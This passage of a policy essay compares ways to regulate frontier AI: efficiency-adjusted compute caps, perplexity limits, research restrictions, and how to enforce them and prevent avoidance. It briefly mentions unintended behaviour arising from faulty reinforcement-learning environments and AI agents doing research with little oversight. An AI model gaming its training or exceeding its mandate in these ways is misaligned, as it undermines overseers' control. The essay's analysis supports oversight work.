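The word "minimal" needs a numerical definition. Commission-endorsed guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, counts an increase in radiation dose as minimal if it uses up no more than 10 percent of the gap between the plant's calculated dose and the regulatory limit. Each change leaves at least 90 percent of the remaining gap. Ten changes that each used the full 10 percent would leave about 35 percent of the original gap (0.9^10), and no number of them would cross the limit. A regulator could apply the same formula to effective compute,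 so that the allowance for small improvements shrank as the developer approached its ceiling.

The nuclear test relies on the operator to judge its own changes, and the operator can misjudge them. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011, largely without a licence amendment. A tube leaked in January 2012, inspectors found early wear in thousands of others, and the plant never restarted. The Commission's inspector general later criticised the agency for missing weaknesses in the company's evaluation, though a full review might also have missed the design error.

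An AI developer would have a stronger motive than a nuclear operator to misjudge whether a method needs review, because the developer wants the efficiency that triggers the review, while the operator gains nothing from a more dangerous plant. The threshold would also be harder to apply, because engineers often can't tell how much a method saves until they have tried it at scale.

The test can also delay safety improvements. For years, nuclear operators put off replacing old analogue controls with digital ones, partly because they were unsure whether shared software would count as creating a new kind of malfunction under the rule. An AI regulator could reduce this problem by publishing examples of changes that never need approval, such as removing illegal images from training data.

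### Lowering the cap as efficiency rises

An efficiency-adjusted cap lets the developer use any method but reduces the compute it may use:

adjusted cap = original cap ÷ efficiency gain

If a method doubles training efficiency, a cap of 10^26 operations falls to 5 × 10^25, which keeps effective compute at 10^26. The developer saves money but can't train a better model.

The regulator could also lower the cap by less than the full gain. Dividing it by the square root of two would lower it to about 7.1 × 10^25 and raise effective compute to 1.4 × 10^26. On a logarithmic scale, capability inputs would then grow half as fast as they otherwise would. A legislature that wanted to slow progress without stopping it could choose openly what fraction of the gain to offset, which is harder to do with a list.

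Lawmakers have drafted versions of this idea for thresholds, though not for caps. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reports that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, at first covered any model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. After objections from industry and others, legislators dropped that clause and added a cost threshold of $100 million, which narrowed the definition. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission can amend that figure to reflect algorithmic improvements.

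Both laws determine only who has duties, so a rough estimate of efficiency is enough. An adjusted cap requires an efficiency figure for each developer, which is hard to measure. Many methods save more compute at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. In the example, the design multiplies effective compute by 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by 4 at 10^25. A regulator that tested the method only at the smaller scale would set the cap at 10^26 ÷ 1.1, or about 9.1 × 10^25 operations. If the gain near the cap were still 4, a developer at the cap would have an effective compute of about 3.6 × 10^26.

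Lowering the cap also changes the scale at which the developer uses the method, which can change the gain. The regulator has to find the cap *C* at which *C* × *g*(*C*) = 10^26, where *g*(*C*) is the gain at *C* operations. Suppose a method gives a factor of 4 at 10^26 operations but only 3.5 near 3 × 10^25. The cap should then be about 2.9 × 10^25, rather than the 2.5 × 10^25 that results from dividing by 4.

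Another error comes from multiplying the separately measured gains of methods that are used together. If one method alone multiplies effective compute by 2 and another by 1.5, multiplying these gains gives 3 and lowers a cap of 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^25. If the two methods together give a gain of only 2.4, the cap should be 4.2 × 10^25, and the lower cap denies the developer a fifth of the effective compute the law was meant to allow. Lowering the cap as each method is adopted doesn't help, because the second method's gain is either 1.2 or 1.6, depending on which came first. The regulator should measure the whole training recipe against a fixed older one. The difference can be large. Multiplying the separate gains that Gundlach's team measured would cut a cap of 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^24, while their combined measurement would cut it only to 1.3 × 10^25.

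Gains also vary by task. A new collection of training data might halve the compute needed for programming and do nothing for medical questions. If the regulator halved the cap, the developer's next model would be as good at programming as before and worse at medicine. The regulator could avoid this by averaging gains over many tasks, but then a developer could concentrate on gains in the dangerous ones.

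The regulator could apply one adjustment to every developer or calculate each developer's separately. A common rate, such as a third less compute each year, is simple and doesn't require anyone to disclose a secret, but it is too strict for companies that have found nothing new and too lenient for the leader. Separate rates are fairer but require testing each developer's recipe. A full-scale comparison would require a second training run as large as the first, so in practice the regulator would train a series of smaller models, as Moonshot did, and extrapolate.

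### Which compute counts

An adjusted cap depends on an accurate count of operations. Casper and colleagues argue that the count should cover all the compute a developer spends on a model, including failed branches and any other model it trains along the way. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which its developer reported as costing under $6 million. They say that figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped train V3.

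Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a "teacher" model and 10^25 to train a smaller "student" that learns from it. A regulator that counted only the student's operations would see a tenfold gain in efficiency, when the developer had just moved computation to the teacher. Counting both models gives a total of 10^26 operations and shows no gain.

Whether to count research toward the compute cap is less clear. Casper and colleagues raise the case of a developer that does basic research on techniques it later uses, and accept that some ambiguity will remain. Moonshot's experiments used about a quarter as much compute as its final run. If a developer with a cap of 10^26 had to count tests in the same proportion, it would have 8 × 10^25 left for the model itself. Muon's saving would then raise effective compute to about 1.5 × 10^26 instead of 1.9 × 10^26. Counting research would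 therefore reduce the gain from any method that needed adapting, without the regulator having to ban the experiments.

Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute used to produce openly available models, data and other resources that a developer obtains free from others. Their history is often impossible to trace, and anyone can start from them, so they add nothing to what is already widely available. The main exception they suggest covers resources that the same developer released recently, for instance within six months before it began the new model. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model and resume training it with a fresh compute allowance. They define a developer to include companies in formal partnership, so two partners couldn't avoid the limit by building on each other's releases.

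The exemption makes sense for datasets and software, but not for published models. The compute originally used to train a published model should still count towards a licensed developer's cap, even if it can only be estimated. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that open models already above a threshold may need separate rules.

They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can justify the claim to an auditor. An adjusted cap should keep that exemption, because a developer with a shrinking allowance would otherwise be tempted to cut back on safety tests to save operations.

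### Limiting the result

If the rules limited the trained model's performance, it wouldn't matter where its methods came from, and the regulator wouldn't have to estimate how much each one improved the model. The regulator could set the limit in terms of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity.

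To calculate it, a tester gives the model text that it did not see in training and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

log-perplexity = average of −log(*p*)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Raising that probability to one half would lower the perplexity to 2, which is better. OpenAI tested its models on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between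 0.68 and 0.70.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His proposal is a voluntary commitment, but a legislature could turn it into a licence condition:

> A licensed developer shall not train a model whose log-perplexity on the regulator's test text is below the permitted level.

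The developer could watch the figure during training and stop when it reached the limit. Muon, better data or a secret purchase would get the developer to the limit sooner, but not past it. One employee of the evaluator METR, speaking personally, called perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration. The remark appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

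Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It published its own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss covers pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, but not reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and receives rewards. The figures below, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) takes from the reply, compare loss with Anthropic's index of general capability.

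| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have barred GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140. The limit would therefore not cover a method that makes reinforcement learning more efficient. A compute cap that included both pretraining and reinforcement learning would at least restrict how many operations a developer could use for the latter.

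The other two drawbacks concern how developers would respond. According to a Chinese account of the reply, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. Developers would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for that stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

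*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model trained never to produce the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick. Subtler changes, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens or a training objective other than predicting the next token, might be hard to tell from honest choices.

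Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare, and Kaplan's curve shows only Anthropic's own trend. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. A licensing regulator would be well placed to build one, since it could keep the text secret and score each model per character instead of per token.

Larsen and colleagues worry more that developers would go on discovering methods they couldn't yet use. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic made a similar point in its reply, saying that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. If efficiency tripled each year and the limit lasted two years, a developer released from it could make up a ninefold gain in one run. Someone might also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues still favour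 the proposal, but would prefer that it also restrict research on pretraining algorithms. A research ban on licensed developers would leave those companies with fewer unused methods, though outsiders would keep publishing new ones.

### Comparing the instruments

| | Approved list | Test for changes | Adjusted cap | Perplexity limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it catches | Any unlisted method the inspectors recognise | Changes the developer reports | Gains the regulator can measure | All gains in pretraining, none in reinforcement learning |
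| Main cost | Reviewing every method | Judging doubtful changes | Measuring whole recipes | Building tests and checking for gaming |
| Speed | Slowest | Fast below the threshold | Fast if a provisional cap applies | Fast once the test exists |
| Risk to safety improvements | High | Moderate | Low, if safety work doesn't count | Low for most changes, but it favours reinforcement learning |
| Effect on unlicensed developers | They can use new methods first | They need no approval | They keep their whole gain | They may pass the limit |

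An approved list gives the regulator the most control over individual methods, because a licensed developer can't use anything new without the regulator's approval. The test for changes could also stop a dangerous method that saved no compute, but only if the developer recognised the danger and reported it. But a list is too hard to maintain as a general limit. The people who keep it would have to understand every technique in a modern training program, and a developer could still hide a new one among thousands of lines of approved code.

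The adjusted cap seems the best basis for a rule meant to hold effective compute steady. A measurement error makes the cap somewhat too high or too low, whereas an error in a list bans a useful method or allows a powerful one. The regulator would use the test for changes to decide when to measure. A developer that reported a new method could use it at once under a provisional cap, based on its own estimate of the gain. If later tests showed a larger gain, the regulator would deduct the excess from the developer's next run and penalize careless estimates.

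This combination would also treat safety improvements better than a list would. A method that made training more stable but saved no compute would not change the cap. But a developer whose safer method used more compute than its old one would have to accept a weaker model unless the regulator raised its cap. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, propose instead that independent assessors judge each company's total risk and that the law set a maximum, which would give companies a reason to agree on algorithms that were ten times less efficient but safer. They consider this the ideal system if regulators could run it well, but admit that its subjective judgements leave it open to incompetence and abuse.

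Another option is to cap the share of a developer's compute that goes to capabilities research, as *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes. Auditors would verify the share. In the paper's illustration, it falls from 64 percent to 19 percent, with most of the difference going to customers. Experiments on a published method would count toward the cap just as experiments on an original one would. A company could still copy a complete public recipe with little compute, so the cap would slow the adaptation of published methods much more than their routine use.

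These instruments don't bind unlicensed developers, who could use new methods freely until they overtook the licensed ones. The simplest remedy is to adjust the licensing threshold along with the cap, using wording like SB 1047's early clause. A company would need a licence if its model was likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^25 operations in 2026. If training became three times as efficient each year, that test would cover runs as small as about 1.1 × 10^24 operations after two years.

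Licensed and unlicensed developers would then keep the same relative positions, but the rule would cover more companies every year. The hardware limits proposed by Scher and colleagues have the same problem. Their treaty would keep any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in monitored facilities. If that limit had to fall threefold a year to keep pace with efficiency, it would drop below the equivalent of one H100 within three years.

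## Proving a link and preventing avoidance

An adjusted cap works the same way wherever a method came from. A limit on research is harder to enforce, because the regulator has to prove that someone did covered research and that the law connects that person to a licensed developer. The table shows what the regulator would have to prove for each kind of link under the rules suggested so far.

| Link | What the regulator has to prove | Most useful records |
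|---|---|---|
| Affiliate | One company controls the other, and the affiliate did covered research | Share registers, voting agreements, rights to appoint directors |
| Contractor | The developer set the aims or agreed to pay before the work ended, and expected the results | Contracts, approved work plans, payments |
| University | The developer knew it was supporting covered research, and chose the project, lent too much computing power or saw results early | Grant register, computing logs, drafts sent for review |
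| Acquired method | The method was unpublished when the developer obtained it through a deal | Deal notice, log of who examined the code |
| Adopted method | A licensed training run used it | Training code, record of the method's origin |

Control is the easiest link to prove, because it usually rests on legal documents. The aims of a contractor's project are harder to prove, since a developer can set them in a phone call. A licence should therefore require the developer to enter every research grant, contract and loan of chips in a register before the work begins, with the topic and the name of the person who approved it. An unregistered payment would then be a breach in itself, regardless of what was agreed by phone.

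The developer should also record where each training method came from. Each entry would list when staff first learned of the method and from whom, which experiments followed, and which licensed run first used it. If Moonshot had held a licence, its entry for Muon would have begun with Jordan's blog post and ended with the Moonlight run. The duty could apply to methods with an expected saving of at least 2 percent, with smaller changes grouped by month.

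A developer could invent a research history after the fact. Sending the regulator a weekly hash of its research logs would make this harder. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a different string. The hash would tell the regulator nothing about the research, but in an investigation the regulator could recalculate it from the logs and compare it with the one it received, to check that nobody had altered them since. A match would not show that the developer had kept complete or honest logs in the first place.

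In a civil case, the regulator would normally have to show that each fact was more likely true than not, while a criminal court would require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Since the developer holds the records, a civil rule could fairly require the developer to prove where a method came from. If a run used a method that saved a lot of compute and the developer could not explain its origin, the regulator could presume that the developer had done covered research and reduce its next allowance. That presumption should not be enough for a prison sentence.

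### What New York's disclosures would reveal

New York's RAISE Act will produce little of this evidence. Large developers must register with a new state office by 1 January 2027, and registration has opened, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The attorney general's new AI unit will lead enforcement, according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* (2026).

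The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a developer to disclose its names, addresses, contacts and larger owners. A private company must also list people who held a stake of at least 5 percent in the previous five years, which might reveal an investor who sold their stake just before a research deal. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the reported facts change materially.

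The statement names the developer's owners but not the companies the developer itself owns, so a research subsidiary would not appear. It also omits grants, contracts, technology licences and hired teams. Large developers must separately send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A discovery that halves the compute needed for training is not an incident, and would appear in the summaries only if the developer thought it made internal use more dangerous.

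The office could probably ask for more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the financial regulator's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad, and the Act lets the office consider extra reporting that would help safety and transparency. But without a research limit to enforce, the office would struggle to explain why it needed a list of grants. The New York State Senate's text includes a duty worth copying, which requires a developer that removes trade secrets from a published document to keep the full version for five years.

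New York's penalties are too small for a research limit. A developer that fails to file its statement, or to correct false information in it, risks $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. If a developer stood to save $500 million on a large training run and saw a one in five chance that the regulator would find out, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 billion to outweigh the gain:

0.2 × $2.5 billion = $500 million

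ControlAI's British bill would fine companies up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company would need sales of $25 billion to face a fine of $2.5 billion, so the threat of losing the licence would matter more for most developers.

### What a donor has to know

The mental element of an offence is what the accused must have known or intended. Suppose a statute says only that a licensed developer may not fund covered research. A developer gives a university laboratory $100,000 with no conditions, and a year later a student there finds a method that halves training compute. The table shows whether the developer has broken the law.

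| Mental element | Nothing suggested efficiency research | The laboratory's website mentioned it, but the donor didn't look | The donor knew, but gave for another reason | The donor gave to encourage it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recklessness | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge | No | No, unless it deliberately avoided finding out | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose | No | No | No | Yes |

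Under strict liability, the regulator would not have to prove what anyone knew or intended, but the donor in the first column could have avoided the offence only by giving nothing. Strict liability suits duties that the developer fully controls, such as keeping the register. A purpose test is easy to escape, because a developer can nearly always name another reason for a gift. A knowledge test, already suggested for university support, avoids both problems.

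Whether a funder was reckless depends heavily on how the rule is worded. Under ControlAI's bill, a court presumes a substantial risk if the activity led to a material improvement in one of several dangerous AI skills. If the bill listed efficiency instead of those skills, the student's discovery would itself be evidence that the gift had been risky, even if nobody could have predicted the discovery. The court would still have to ask what a reasonable person with the same "knowledge, expertise, and resources" would have done. A frontier developer would therefore face a stricter test than a charity, because the developer's staff can read a research proposal and see where it might lead.

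### Personal liability, self-reporting and inspection

On 8 September 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's campaign draft as a private member's bill, a kind that rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support the bill but is considering narrower measures. Even so, the bill contains the most detailed enforcement clauses available for a research limit.

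Clause 22 treats individuals as guilty if they are wholly or partly responsible for another person's offence, or take part in activities that contribute to it. If a research limit applied this rule to developers' offences, a research director who approved a secret project could be prosecuted personally. That would probably deter managers more than a fine that shareholders pay.

But the clause also covers outsiders who take part in activities that contribute to the developer's offence, such as a contractor's engineer or a professor with an unlawful grant. It would therefore criminalise people whom an actor-based rule is supposed to leave free. An AI statute should limit personal liability to the developer's directors, managers and employees.

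The bill gives individuals a defence if they can show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took "all reasonable steps" to avoid it. The grants officer who approved the $100,000 gift could probably show a lack of intent, but would fail the second part if the laboratory's website described its work on efficient training. The third part might require the officer to read the laboratory's papers every year, which would bring back the supervision that a knowledge test avoids. A research limit would be fairer if it accepted completing a published list of checks as enough and, unlike the bill, offered companies the same defence.

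The self-reporting scheme in clause 23 of the bill would protect people who report accidental results, but only if they had taken prescribed precautions. It would also reduce the liability of someone who reports another person's offence before being investigated for the same offence or a related one. Applied to an efficiency limit, the scheme would help an engineer who repairs an unstable training run and notices that the repair also saves compute. The developer could report the saving and continue under a provisional cap. Without such protection, its staff would have a good reason not to measure the saving.

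Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records, demand explanations and test AI systems without the owner's staff watching. They would need reasonable grounds to suspect one of the main offences, unless the person or premises were already subject to monitoring duties. The clause doesn't require the suspect to own the premises, so inspectors investigating a developer might enter the laboratory of a university that had done nothing wrong. A preservation notice, also available under the bill, would be a gentler first step. It would require the university to keep relevant records without any accusation of wrongdoing, and the regulator could then ask a court for a warrant.

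### Interviews and whistleblowers

Article IX of the draft treaty relies more on people than on documents. An agency in each country would stay in contact with researchers whose work is close to the restricted subjects, impose penalties and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. An international division could also arrange interviews, monitor where researchers work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

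The two published texts differ on who would conduct the interviews and supply the auditors. In Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China do both, and a researcher's home state may observe. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* gives both jobs to the staff of an international agency, and provides for monitoring researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their employment.

An actor-based rule could use a lighter version. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Interviewing each of the 5,000 for two hours a year would take 10,000 hours, or about six people working full time. The regulator could then follow up on the outsiders they named. It would not need to monitor where anyone lived. But a list of staff who had moved from developers to their contractors would help it find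 spun-off teams.

Interviews might also produce better answers under a limit on licensed developers than under the treaty, where a scientist who describes banned research risks a penalty. A contractor's researcher would have done nothing unlawful and could freely say who set the aims and who received the results. Clause 22 of the British bill would remove that advantage by making the researcher a suspect.

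Article X protects whistleblowers, including employees, contractors, suppliers and researchers. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would prevent them from reporting a violation. This would be especially useful for contract research, where the contract that links the developer to the research often forbids the contractor to talk about that link.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called verification of the treaty's research ban one of the plan's weak points and said he was unsure whether these methods would work. He was worried about one government hiding a project from another. A national regulator has an easier task because it can order a licensed company to produce its files.

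### When two groups find the same method

Similar code doesn't prove that a method passed from one group to another, because researchers who read the same papers often have the same idea. Suppose a start-up publishes a method on 10 May, and a licensed developer uses it in a training run in June. The developer may have taken the method from the paper, developed it independently or obtained it privately from the start-up.

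If the law bans discovery but allows the use of published methods, a developer accused of discovering a method will say that it copied the method from a paper. In trade-secret cases, by contrast, a company accused of copying can defend itself by proving that it found the idea independently. Under a ban on discovery, a developer that proved this would be admitting that it broke the law.

Dates would settle some cases. If hashed logs show that the developer tested the method on 20 April, the developer did not learn it from the published paper, though its staff might have reviewed the manuscript or heard the start-up give a talk. Small, arbitrary details can also help. Another group might decide to rescale Muon's changes as Moonshot did, but it would be less likely to choose the same factor of 0.2. A shared mistake would be even stronger evidence.

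Sometimes the developer's engineers will have had the idea first and obeyed the law by not testing it. If an engineer writes down an untested idea in April and someone with no link to the developer publishes it in May, the developer should be as free to use it as any other licence holder. Otherwise its staff would stop writing ideas down.

If the developer did test the method unlawfully in April, publication in May should not excuse the test. But a permanent bar on a method that everyone else may use would be excessive. Courts in trade-secret cases sometimes limit an injunction to the length of the head start that the wrongdoer gained. A regulator could likewise fine the developer and make it wait some months before using the method.

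### Research by AI agents

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, make authorship hard to establish because one agent may propose a method and another may test it before any person reads a summary. ControlAI's bill restricts AI research by systems with "material autonomy", but a company could escape that definition by having an employee approve each stage in advance, even if the employee understood little of the work.

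An efficiency limit doesn't need to identify an author:

> Research that an AI system carries out on a licensed developer's behalf is the developer's research, whether or not a person chose the topic or approved the work.

"On the developer's behalf" excludes customers who use the developer's models for their own projects. It covers an agent that finds a way to skip half the operations in a training run after the developer tells it to finish the run within budget.

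Knowledge is a poor standard of liability for an AI agent's discovery, because a developer could avoid liability by not reading the agent's logs. A recklessness standard would work better. It would require the developer to instruct its agents not to do covered research, to keep their instructions, code and test results, and to search those records for large savings. Agents can leave fuller records than people, but there may be too many for inspectors to read without software.

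AI agents also weaken Article IX's methods. Scher pointed out that tracking people is fairly convenient while people do the research, but inspectors will have to find out what the models are working on if AI systems do most of it. An agent has no employment history, and a project staffed mostly by agents may involve only one or two people who could become whistleblowers.

### Anti-avoidance clauses and their alternatives

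Suppose an engineer at a licensed developer takes six months' unpaid leave, rents chips with personal savings, finds an efficiency method and publishes it. The engineer then returns to work and receives a large bonus. If nobody can prove an earlier promise, the rules on contractors and acquisitions would not cover this arrangement, because the developer did not set the project's aims, pay for it in advance or obtain an unpublished method.

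A general anti-avoidance clause is meant for cases that the drafter did not foresee. The summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act by Sanders and Casar mentions penalties for attempts to "violate or circumvent" its bans, which appears to be the only wording of this kind in an AI proposal. Tax law has more developed models. Britain's general anti-abuse rule, in force since 2013, applies if a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement and the arrangement was not a reasonable course of action under the tax rules. The tax authority has to prove both parts, and must first ask an independent panel for its opinion. An AI version could read:

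> The regulator may treat covered research as a licensed developer's own if (a) a main purpose of an arrangement is to give the developer the benefit of that research, which it could not lawfully conduct, and (b) the arrangement is contrary to the stated aims of this Act.

The purpose test is too broad by itself, because a developer that pays for a scientific journal also wants to benefit from research it is not allowed to do. The second test has to exclude the journal, which it can do only if the statute states its aims. The engineer's published method does no harm if the aim is to stop licensed developers from gaining secret leads, but the arrangement defeats the statute if the aim is to slow the growth of effective compute.

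Under such a clause, a university that receives an unusual offer can't tell whether the regulator will later object, and a cautious developer will withdraw harmless offers. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand. The clause should therefore have only civil consequences, such as a lower compute allowance.

Other devices give clearer answers but are easier to plan around.

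| Device | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-line limit | No loan of computing power above 10^22 operations | Anyone can check it | Developers will stop just below it |
| Small-sum exemption | Up to $100,000 a year for each laboratory | Small gifts need no lawyer | Many small gifts can support one programme |
| Advance ruling | The regulator answers a question about one project | Certainty before the work starts | Slow, and only as good as the facts supplied |
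| Safe harbour | A gift is lawful if the donor follows listed steps | Certainty without an application | Developers will design deals to fit the list |

A developer could spend $5 million without losing the exemption by giving $100,000 to each of 50 laboratories, so the statute should count gifts with a common aim together. Money is also a poor measure of what a developer can learn from an experiment. Moonshot's three tests of weight decay used a total of about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, and even an exemption of 10^21 operations per project would have allowed two of them.

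A safe harbour is the best way to protect the donor of an unrestricted gift. It could cover any gift if an independent panel chose the recipient, the donor received no early results, and the developer entered the gift in its register. Gifts outside the safe harbour would not automatically be unlawful, but the donor would have to rely on the ordinary rules or ask for a ruling.

The regulator should have a deadline for rulings, perhaps 30 days, because Ameritech's request under the Bell decree went unanswered for more than five years. It should publish each ruling without names so that other laboratories can use it. A ruling based on full and accurate facts should protect the developer even from the anti-avoidance clause. A safe harbour should give weaker protection, because a developer might combine several protected gifts into one research programme.

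### Links that cross borders

ControlAI's bill creates no offence for activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom. If a London developer's foreign affiliate did efficiency research on foreign chips, a court would have to decide whether a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps had taken place in the UK. The London board's approval of the research might not be enough to meet that test. A licence condition avoids the problem because it can cover research by the developer and the companies it controls, wherever they do it.

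A regulator may have no power to give orders to a foreign parent, but it could refuse the subsidiary a licence until the parent accepted the same limit. New York's Act applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. A research limit with that scope would cover foreign developers that sell their models in the country, but inspectors would need access to training records held abroad.

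A licensed developer can break the law at home by paying a foreign university for covered research, even though the regulator has no authority over the researchers there. This is hard to prove because the regulator usually can't compel the university to produce its files. The developer's licence could forbid it to fund research abroad unless the grant agreement requires the university to keep records and share them. Some universities would refuse, or their local law would prevent them from agreeing, and the developer would have to fund other work.

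A project can also involve several countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. They drafted the treaty's long list of forbidden assistance partly so that each of the three governments would have something to prohibit. A national law on licensed developers needs only the first government to act, although the evidence may be in the other two countries.

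States outside an agreement pose the greatest problem. The treaty would presume against selling AI chips to them and would encourage members to watch for dangerous projects there, but it wouldn't by itself stop them from renting monitored chips in member countries. If a licensed developer buys a method from a firm in such a state, inspectors can't check who paid for the research, so the developer should have to prove the method's origin before using it. If the firm publishes the method instead, the developer can truthfully record a public paper as the method's source, even if the developer's own money reached the firm through a third company.
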